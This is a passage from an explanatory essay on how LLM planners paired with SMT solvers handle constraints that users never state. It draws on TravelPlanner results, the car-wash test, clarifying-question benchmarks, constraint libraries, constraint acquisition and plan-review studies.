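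Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare incomplete objectives with incomplete contracts in economics. A contract can't specify what should happen in every situation, partly because anticipating every situation and writing it down takes too much work. When something unforeseen happens, the people involved can renegotiate or go to court, but a solver has only the encoding to work from.

Some tasks have a complete list of constraints. The rules of Blocksworld define the puzzle, so no hidden condition can make a correct plan fail. A factory with a fixed set of machines may come close to having one after years of corrections. The qualification problem is much worse for travel, where a new customer may have a need that no earlier customer had.

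### Who supplied the common sense in TravelPlanner

Eight of TravelPlanner's constraints never appear in the requests, yet the solver-backed system handled them almost perfectly, which might look like evidence against this limit. The table shows Hao and colleagues' results on the 180 validation requests.

| System | Delivered a plan | Commonsense checks passed | Plans passing all commonsense checks |
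|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest-first baseline, no language model | 100% | 74.4% | 0% |
| Direct planner, GPT-4 | 100% | 80.4% | 17.2% |
| Direct planner, o1-preview | 100% | 79.6% | 15.0% |
| Formaliser with Z3, GPT-4 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The solver-backed system delivered plans for 95% of the requests, and every plan it delivered passed all eight checks. The direct planner passed most checks but usually failed at least one. If each check had an independent 80.4% chance of success, about 17.5% of plans would pass all eight, close to the actual figure. The reasoning model o1-preview did no better than GPT-4 on these checks, although it met all the traveller's stated constraints more often (37.8% of plans compared with 22.2%).

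The designers of the solver-backed system wrote the eight constraints into its worked examples, so the system didn't discover them itself. The steps in those examples rule out repeated restaurants, repeated attractions, and self-driving alongside a flight or taxi. They also require each stay to meet the accommodation's minimum length. The designers could write the right constraints because the benchmark's rules are public.

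Even the experiment with new kinds of constraint depended on human help. Hao and colleagues added several lines to the prompt about non-stop flights, particular airlines and kinds of attraction. The model then wrote the steps without a new worked example, which is useful, but someone had already identified what the encoding should cover.

None of TravelPlanner's 13 constraints limits the length of a journey, so the benchmark doesn't penalise the long taxi rides in the published Minnesota plan. On the day of the 16-hour ride to Minneapolis, the travellers also visit a sculpture garden and go out for dinner, so they would have to leave Atlanta well before dawn. On the last day, they have lunch in St. Cloud and then take a taxi home, which takes 17 hours and 19 minutes and gets them to Atlanta on the morning of the sixth day.

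Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, who developed Behavior Forest, criticise solver-based methods for usually relying on "precise and complete constraint modeling". Their system uses a language model to extract constraints from the request, including implicit preferences. This may catch a preference the traveller hints at, but it would still miss a need for wheelchair access if the request gave no hint of it.

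### What the direct planner was told

The comparison is unfair because the two systems received different information about the eight constraints. The direct planner was prompted to use only the data provided, follow the format of a sample plan and make all details "align with commonsense". The table compares these instructions with the solver-backed system's examples. The last column gives GPT-4-Turbo's lowest and highest pass rates across the easy, medium and hard test requests when it planned directly with all the data supplied.

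| Constraint | Direct planner's prompt | Solver system's examples | Direct pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within sandbox | stated | choices come from database searches | 71.5–79.3% |
| Complete information | shown by the format | variables for journeys, meals and lodging | 94.5–96.4% |
| Within current city | shown by the format | written in | 80.8–89.1% |
| Reasonable city route | sample plan returns home | written in | 99.1–99.7% |
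| Diverse restaurants | not mentioned | written in | 87.8–91.1% |
| Diverse attractions | not mentioned | written in | 100% |
| Non-conflicting transportation | not mentioned | written in | 56.5–87.5% |
| Minimum nights stay | not mentioned | written in | 28.8–37.4% |

The sample plan was also a poor guide. It has the traveller eat at the same café twice, which breaks the constraint against repeating restaurants. The request printed above it is for a week in Illinois without flights, but the plan is for three days in Charlotte and includes two flights. A model could reasonably infer from this sample that only the format matters.

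The gap between 17.2% and 95.0% has at least two causes. The solver searched better, and the people who designed its prompts had given it more information. The data doesn't separate these causes cleanly, but stating the minimum stay in the request might not have helped the direct planner much. Every request stated the budget, and the planner still kept to it in only 25.1–37.4% of cases, about as rarely as it met the unstated minimum stay. Xie and colleagues point out that both constraints require looking ahead across the whole trip, which the models of the time did badly.

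The prompts for two other planning strategies, ReAct and Reflexion, included a sentence saying that meals and attractions should be diverse. On the validation set, GPT-4-Turbo with Reflexion passed all eight checks in 6.1% of cases, compared with 17.2% for the direct planner. The strategies differ in other ways, and the Reflexion runs often ended without a plan, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that sentence.

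Other results suggest that information about unstated constraints matters a lot. *RePrompt* (2024) describes a method that automatically improves prompts using records of earlier attempts. On TravelPlanner, it raised the final pass rate of a system without a solver, mainly because more plans had a reasonable city route. Hao and colleagues also report that o1-preview reached 65% when critics checked its drafts, up from 10.0% without them. The critics were based on the benchmark's own constraints, so their feedback revealed the unstated ones. But the critics also pointed out violations of stated constraints, and the model had several attempts, so revealing the unstated constraints can explain only part of the gain.

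### Unstated norms in direct planning

The restaurant results favour direct planning. A planner that chose nine meals at random from a typical city's 30 restaurants would avoid repeats only about a quarter of the time, but GPT-4-Turbo avoided them in about 90% of plans. It did so although nobody had told it to and the sample plan contained repeats. The model probably learned this norm from its training text. An SMT solver won't systematically avoid repeats unless the encoding includes a constraint against them.

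Newer tests show that language models are unreliable at inferring unstated constraints. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), one test began as a question on the social network Mastodon about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Four well-known assistants recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The missing condition, that the car must be at the car wash, is closer to the qualification problem than to the frame problem, which some commenters mentioned. The frame problem is mainly about representing what an action leaves unchanged.

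*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on several versions of this question and two similar scenarios. It compared the probabilities each model gave to the two possible answers for each of 18 prompts. Six of the models got a combined 9 of 108 answers right. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18 right. The models had to answer immediately, so the test doesn't show what they would do after long reasoning.

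The researchers also varied the distance and used a trip to a coffee shop as a control. For both trips, the models' preference for walking fell with distance along a similar S-shaped curve. The unstated condition lowered the curve for the car wash by a roughly constant amount, but a short distance could still outweigh it. The models weighed the condition against distance, when it should have ruled out walking at any distance.

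A solver would treat it as a strict rule, but only if the formaliser wrote it down:

```
s.add(car_washed)
s.add(Implies(car_washed, drive))    # the car has to be there
```

If the formaliser overlooks the same thing as the models in the test, it will omit the second line. If the objective is to save fuel, the solver will then prove that walking is the best plan.

Small changes to a prompt can also affect whether a model notices the condition. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a structured reasoning prompt called STAR. With this prompt alone, the model recommended driving in all 100 runs. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt from a real product, it recommended driving in 0 of 20 runs with one version and 6 of 20 with another. With the second version, seven answers identified the condition, but only two of those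 clearly recommended driving. The tests cover one question and one model, so they show that this behaviour can be fragile but not how often it fails in planning.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) covers a wider set of requirements, with 60 plausible ones across three tasks. The researchers left some out of the prompts and measured how well the outputs still met them. Models could often guess the missing requirements, but not consistently, and their performance on these was more likely to get worse after a model update. Putting all the requirements into one prompt also lowered performance, because the models had trouble following long instructions. A company that relies on a direct planner to meet unstated requirements might therefore find that some are no longer met when it switches to a new model.

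A language model can discover many of a user's needs even if the user doesn't mention them. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests this with 205 scenarios in which a model can find unstated requirements by examining a simulated device. In one example, a user with impaired vision asks for help with setting up video calls, and the model should also turn on larger text, high contrast and voice guidance. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of scenarios. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed, so this figure is a poor guide to performance on everyday requests. The results still show that models from early 2026 could miss needs they were able to discover.

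This kind of test resembles the wheelchair example more than the car wash does. Anyone who knows about cars can work out that the car has to be at the car wash, but general knowledge doesn't reveal that a particular traveller uses a wheelchair. A planner might find this in earlier bookings if it has access to them. The solver can use that information only if someone turns it into a constraint, while a direct planner might use it without being told to, or might ignore it.

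### Reading an encoding

One practical advantage of an encoding over a direct planner is that people can read it. A travel agent who knows the customer can see that none of the small trip's three constraints concerns access. The agent can add the missing constraint, and the solver will enforce it in every later run of that code. A direct planner gives the agent a finished plan to inspect, but no list of the requirements the model considered. Adding a sentence about access to the prompt makes a suitable hotel more likely but does not guarantee one.

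Real encodings are harder to read than this. A seven-day trip in Hao and colleagues' system has separate variables for 21 meals, and most travellers can't read Z3 code. The English steps are easier to follow, but readers still have to notice when a constraint is missing. A wheelchair user would probably notice quickly that the accommodation steps don't mention access, but an employee checking hundreds of bookings for strangers might not.

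### No direct comparison yet

A brief search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that withhold a constraint and then compare solver-backed planning with direct planning. *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark for planning under constraints on the order of events, states all its constraints in the prompt. The TREK travel benchmark and the scenarios by Sirdeshmukh and Wetter test unstated needs, but only with models that plan or act without a solver.

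TravelPlanner would be convenient for such an experiment. Researchers could delete the steps about repeated restaurants and minimum stays from the worked examples, leave the benchmark's checks unchanged, and have the same model plan directly from the same data for comparison. I expect the direct planner to do better on restaurants, since it avoids repeats in about 90% of cases. Both systems would probably do badly on minimum stays.

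The cheapest-first baseline pursues one formal objective and has no commonsense constraints, so it gives a rough idea of how a solver without those constraints would behave, though it isn't a solver itself. On the validation set, its plans met all the stated constraints more often than those GPT-4 produced as a direct planner (37.8% compared with 22.2%), but none of the baseline's plans passed all eight commonsense checks.

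## Finding missing constraints before and after solving

In the previous section, a travel agent who knew the customer found the missing access constraint by reading the encoding. Most requests have no reader who knows the customer, and the solver gives no warning because it has found a plan. Someone or something else has to supply the constraint, either before the formaliser writes the encoding, while people can still check it, or after the solver returns a plan.

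### Clarifying questions

LLMFP's definer prompts the model to think of unmentioned constraints by itself. A model can also ask the user about them. *Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models do this before they formalise an optimisation problem.

The OR-Clarify benchmark hides 178 requirements across 100 problems. Each complete problem was split into single facts. The setting and the numbers stayed visible, and about half of the facts about the objective, constraints and assumptions were hidden. A fact was not hidden if the remaining text already settled it. For example, 15,000 available production hours are plainly an upper limit, but a demand of 1,000 units might or might not allow late delivery. A language model plays the user and answers only the question asked. The tested model gets credit for a requirement only if it asks about that requirement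 specifically, so "Is there anything else?" earns no credit.

Ge and colleagues call a description complete if every plausible way of filling its gaps leads to the same formal structure. By this definition, the small trip is incomplete if the traveller might plausibly use a wheelchair. But travellers might also have allergies, heavy luggage or a fear of flying, so almost any travel request would be incomplete, and the model still has to judge which gaps to ask about.

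The table shows results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The success rate is the share of runs in which the model recovered all the requirements rated most important. A silent assumption is a hidden requirement that the model treats as settled without asking, such as whether a courier returns to the depot.

| Method | Form of answer | Success rate | Questions per run | Silent assumptions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
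| Simple prompt | free text | 47.2% | 3.2 | 0.68 |
| Interview stage adapted from ORPilot | free text | 58.3% | 4.9 | 0.27 |
| InterOPT | free text | 53.8% | 4.8 | 0.56 |
| Simple prompt | multiple choice | 50.6% | 2.4 | 0.69 |
| InterOPT | multiple choice | 67.5% | 10.0 | 0.37 |

InterOPT, Ge and colleagues' method, keeps a list of open gaps in categories such as time limits and business rules, and aims each question at one gap. Removing the list lowered its success rate with multiple-choice answers from 67.5% to 56.4%. The full method asked about four times as many questions as the simple prompt. A company planning its supply chain might accept that more readily than someone booking a weekend trip. With free-text answers, InterOPT stopped too early in 40.6% of runs. Newer or larger models didn't remove the problem either. With a simple prompt, the best of four models, Opus 4.8, reached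 a success rate of 58.3%.

Missing numbers are easier to find than missing rules, because the formaliser has to put some number in the code even when the request doesn't give one. *SAILOR* (Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández, 2026) describes a program that looks for numbers in the code that don't appear in the request. The program treats them as guesses, asks the user about them, inserts the answers and runs the solver again. On 1,723 problems from seven datasets, the final objective value was correct in 27.0% to 87.6% of cases, depending on the dataset. Without questions, the range was 5.6% to 34.2%. The program asked an average of 1.4 to 5.7 questions per problem.

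These results are optimistic because the simulated user always knew the exact value and revealed it even when the program asked only whether it was above some threshold. A real manager may not know what an hour of overtime costs. The method also can't repair an encoding with the wrong structure. On the dataset with the lowest score, the success rate was only 46.0% even when the description contained every number, so missing numbers were far from the only difficulty. The method wouldn't catch the missing access constraint either, because there is no suspicious number where that constraint should be.

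*QuestBench* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous problems, which have several readings that can each be solved, from underspecified ones, which can't be solved without more information. The wheelchair user's request appears to be neither, because it has one obvious reading and the solver finds a plan for it. A model that asks for clarification only when a request has several readings or can't be solved will therefore not ask about access.

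### Constraint libraries

An expert who has planned many trips knows which needs travellers forget to mention, and can write constraints for them once. For the small trip, such a library could contain this rule:

```
wheelchair = Bool('wheelchair')
s.add(Implies(wheelchair, central))   # only the central hotel is step-free
```

The rule alone doesn't change the result. The request doesn't mention a wheelchair, so Z3 can assign either value to the new variable. It sets `wheelchair` to false and returns the outer hotel again. The program has to get the actual value from a customer profile or by asking the customer. A library is therefore most useful with clarifying questions, because its variables give the model a list of things to ask about.

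The factory-planning system in *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* uses a library of this kind. Experts describe what each machine can do, with its inputs and limits, and a program converts the descriptions into SMT constraints. The language model doesn't write the constraints, but it can propose changes to them, which the user must approve. When a user reported a broken conveyor, for example, the system removed the conveyor from the library and found a plan that used other machines.

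The system correctly handled all four satisfiable planning requests and all five cases that needed changes to the library. These are small numbers from one laboratory, and there was no study of non-expert users. In two of five repetitions of a request with conflicting constraints, the model proposed making the destination of a transport step the same as its starting point. This resolved the conflict, but the planner then left out the transport the user had wanted. The library described the machines correctly but had no rule about the user's goal.

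The main drawback is the expert time required. *Planning in the Dark* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2025) cites earlier work in which an expert needed 59 rounds of correction to fix the action rules that a language model had written for a single domain. A factory can benefit from that effort over years of production, but a library for travel would need regular additions and would still cover only the needs its writers had thought of.

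### Learning constraints from accepted and rejected plans

People often find it easier to reject a plan than to list their requirements. In *constraint acquisition*, which Christian Bessiere and colleagues have studied for many years, a program learns constraints from such judgments. It starts with a list of candidate constraints and uses two rules:

- If the user accepts a plan, none of the candidates that the plan breaks can be a real constraint.
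- If the user rejects a plan, at least one of the candidates that it breaks must be real.

Suppose the traveller in the wheelchair doesn't want to visit the museum, so three trips fit the $600 budget. The program has three candidates.

| Trip | Step-free hotel | Evening flight | Cost at most $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| morning, outer ($520) | broken | broken | broken |
| evening, outer ($400) | broken | met | met |
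| evening, central ($500) | met | met | met |

The program first shows the morning flight with the outer hotel, and the traveller rejects it. Any of the three candidate constraints could be the reason. The program then shows the evening flight with the same hotel, a trip that breaks only the constraint that the hotel must be step-free. When the traveller rejects this trip too, the program learns that the constraint applies, although the traveller never mentioned access.

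The program can also ask about part of a plan, such as the outer hotel without a specific flight. A refusal then has fewer possible reasons. In 2023, Bessiere and colleagues published a method based on such partial queries.

This works only if the right constraint is on the list. Without "step-free hotel", the program could not explain the second refusal, because the evening trip to the outer hotel satisfies both remaining candidate constraints. It could infer that its list was incomplete, but not which constraint was missing.

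The number of questions also grows with the list of candidate constraints. If each of 20 candidates could be real or not, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations, and in the worst case a yes-or-no answer rules out at most half of those remaining. The program may need at least 20 answers, even though the traveller could have explained the same thing in one sentence.

A company could have the program learn from old bookings instead of asking questions, but it may then learn coincidences. If every accepted trip happened to include an evening flight, the program might conclude that travellers refuse to fly in the morning. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by asking the user further questions. *Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples* (2026) and *Learning Size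 Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (2026) continue the research on learning from examples, but using constraint acquisition to complete a language model's encoding of a trip or schedule appears to have only been proposed so far.

### Translating the encoding back into plain language

Once the encoding exists, a program can translate it back so that the user can approve it without reading code. For the small trip, the user would see this:

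- You want to visit the museum.
- A visit to the museum requires the morning flight.
- The flight and two nights in the hotel may cost at most $600.

If the formaliser had encoded the cost of only one night, the last line would show one night, and the traveller could correct it before the solver ran. The translation should come from fixed templates or from a model that sees only the code, because a model that also sees the request might repeat it instead of describing the code, which would hide the mistake.

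*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) tests a version of this method for linear temporal logic (LTL). The model writes a formula and shows which part of it corresponds to which phrase in the original sentence. The user can edit, delete or add these pairs, and the model then writes a new formula.

One sentence in the test was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The model's formula required *b* to hold exactly two steps later. The expert who wrote the sentence meant that *b* must hold either at the same time as *a* or one step later. Correcting the part of the formula for "b must hold in the next two steps" fixed the whole formula.

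Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult. The first formula was correct for 16 of them (44.4%), and after at most three rounds of corrections, 31 were correct (86.11%). The 15 corrected formulas needed 1.86 rounds on average.

The gain is large, but each item was a single sentence with at most five basic facts, and the model was OpenAI's Codex from 2022. Cosler and colleagues also report that they made the corrections themselves. They knew the logic and had the experts' formulas for comparison. A traveller checking a long list of constraints would have neither advantage, so the figures are weak evidence about trips or schedules.

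The method also starts from the user's own phrases, so it can show that the model misunderstood "two nights" but not that a requirement for access is missing if the user never mentioned it. In the list for the small trip, the traveller would have to notice that a fourth line was missing. A system with a constraint library could help by listing the rules it hasn't applied, for instance "Step-free access: not required". This suggestion is untested, and users might pay little attention to a long list of unused rules.

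### Comparing independently written encodings

Another way to check an encoding is to have several models, or several runs of one model, formalise the same request. If the encodings use the same variables, the solver can look for a plan on which they disagree. Suppose one charges for two nights and the other for one:

```
rate = If(central, 160, 110)
A = flight + 2 * rate <= 600
B = flight + rate <= 600

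s = Solver()
s.add(museum, Implies(museum, morning))
s.add(Xor(A, B))        # a trip that only one of them allows
print(s.check())
```

Z3 prints "sat" and returns the morning flight with the central hotel, a combination that costs $620 under the first encoding and $460 under the second. The program can ask the user whether the stay is one night or two. If Z3 had printed "unsat", the two encodings would have allowed the same trips.

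Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn generate many versions of each action's rules to avoid relying on one expert's interpretation. Up to 15 instances of a language model write PDDL rules for every action in a domain. A program then combines the versions in every possible way, so ten versions of each of four actions would give 10,000 domain files. A second program reduces this number by measuring how close each rule is in meaning to the description of the action and discarding the poor matches. A planner tests the remaining combinations, and the system ranks the resulting plans by the same measure.

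With ten instances and detailed descriptions, the planner could solve 10.9% of 31,483 combinations. Filtering left 1,051 combinations, of which it could solve 23.0%. Without filtering, the detailed descriptions led to 3,419 solvable combinations, while descriptions by people who didn't know PDDL led to 8,039. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn attribute the higher number to the ambiguity of those people's descriptions. In a domain about shelving books, some versions let the robot stack books only if they were in the same category. The original request didn't settle this, so comparing the versions reveals a useful question to ask the user.

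Agreement between encodings is much weaker evidence than disagreement. Suppose a model omits 20% of the requirements that matter each time it writes an encoding. If the omissions are independent, three encodings will all omit a given requirement only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But if the model always omits the same 20%, comparing the encodings won't reveal any of the missing requirements.

Shared omissions are likely because the formalisers work from the same request and have often been trained on similar texts. Adding more models won't reveal the wheelchair if the request doesn't mention it. Even when general knowledge would be enough to infer a constraint, different models can miss the same one, as six of the seven models did in the car-wash test. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn used instances of a single model family, GLM, and didn't measure shared omissions. Their filter wouldn't help with these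 omissions, since it favours rules close to the description.

### Objections to a solved plan

A finished plan gives the user something concrete to object to. For the small trip, Z3 might first return the morning flight and the outer hotel for $520. The traveller sees that the hotel has steps at the entrance and says they use a wheelchair. The program adds step-free access as a labelled constraint, which makes the encoding unsatisfiable, as in the previous section. The core lists the museum, the budget and the step-free hotel. The traveller decides to pay $20 more, so the program raises the budget to $620, and Z3 returns the morning flight with the central hotel. If the traveller then objects to something else, such as the taxi from the airport, the process repeats.

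The round works only if the plan shows the relevant feature. "Outer hotel, $520" would have told the traveller nothing about the steps.

The program also has to find out the reason for an objection. If a traveller rejects a hotel because it has steps and the program rules out only that hotel, the solver might return the next cheapest one with steps, and then another. A constraint requiring step-free access removes them all at once. But a program can also generalise too far, for example by avoiding all morning flights because a traveller disliked one that left at 5 a.m. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) proposes testing a constraint inferred from a comment before the system commits to it.

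Showing several different plans can reveal more than showing one. After each plan, the program can add a constraint requiring the next one to use, say, a different hotel or flight. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn found an unstated preference by accident when expert assessors compared plans for a dungeon game. The assessors ranked a direct planner's plans above the symbolic planner's and even above the reference plan. The direct planner had the character pick up a sword, which the symbolic planner left out because the goal didn't require it. The assessors preferred to be prepared for danger. It might therefore be worth showing a direct planner's draft next to the solver's plan, even if the draft breaks some constraints.

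### Measurements of plan review

The largest gain comes from *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026), in which optimisation assistants assigned each of ten San Francisco schools to one of three start times, which allows 59,049 schedules. Language models played parents, principals and other stakeholders. Each had a hidden formula for scoring schedules but described its preferences in ordinary language. The assistants found the stakeholder's best schedule in 65% of conversations. After a single exchange, they found it in 17%, even when the stakeholder tried to explain everything at the start.

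This supports reviewing plans over several rounds, although the conversations also included clarifying questions, so the gain doesn't come from objections alone. The simulated stakeholders had an advantage over real ones because their formulas scored every schedule. A real parent might not notice that a new start time clashes with the school bus until the first day of term.

In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) describe a similar loop for a PDDL-style planner, which they tested with lay users. The user sees a sample plan for a parent's afternoon and might reply "never bring kids shopping". A language model translates this into a temporal goal, and the planner looks for a new plan. If goals conflict, the system explains what the user would have to give up, such as a sports match to make time for cooking dinner. In a pilot study, people often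 struggled to think of questions about the plan, so Fouilhé and colleagues had a model suggest some. A system that relies on users to object without prompting may therefore receive few objections.

*Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (2025) reports a study in which 28 employees of a company called Terranova revised computed work schedules, either by hand or with a tool that explained the schedules. They produced better schedules in less time with the tool. The task was to respond to last-minute changes, so the result doesn't show how many missing constraints the employees would have found.

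User studies of *U-Define* found that people were more satisfied when they could set both hard and soft constraints. The tool showed which constraints a plan met, and users could then add or relax constraints. But satisfaction doesn't measure whether a plan met needs that nobody had entered.

A language model can also review the plan in place of a person, as in LLMFP's self-assessment or the critics of LLM-Modulo. This takes none of the user's time and can catch a plan that anyone would find absurd, such as one with a 16-hour taxi ride. But the reviewer may miss the same constraints as the formaliser, and it lacks information the user left out, such as that they use a wheelchair. The model could at least list the features of the plan that would matter to some travellers, such as steps at the entrance, and leave the judgment to the user. How often such a list would prompt a useful objection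 has not been measured.
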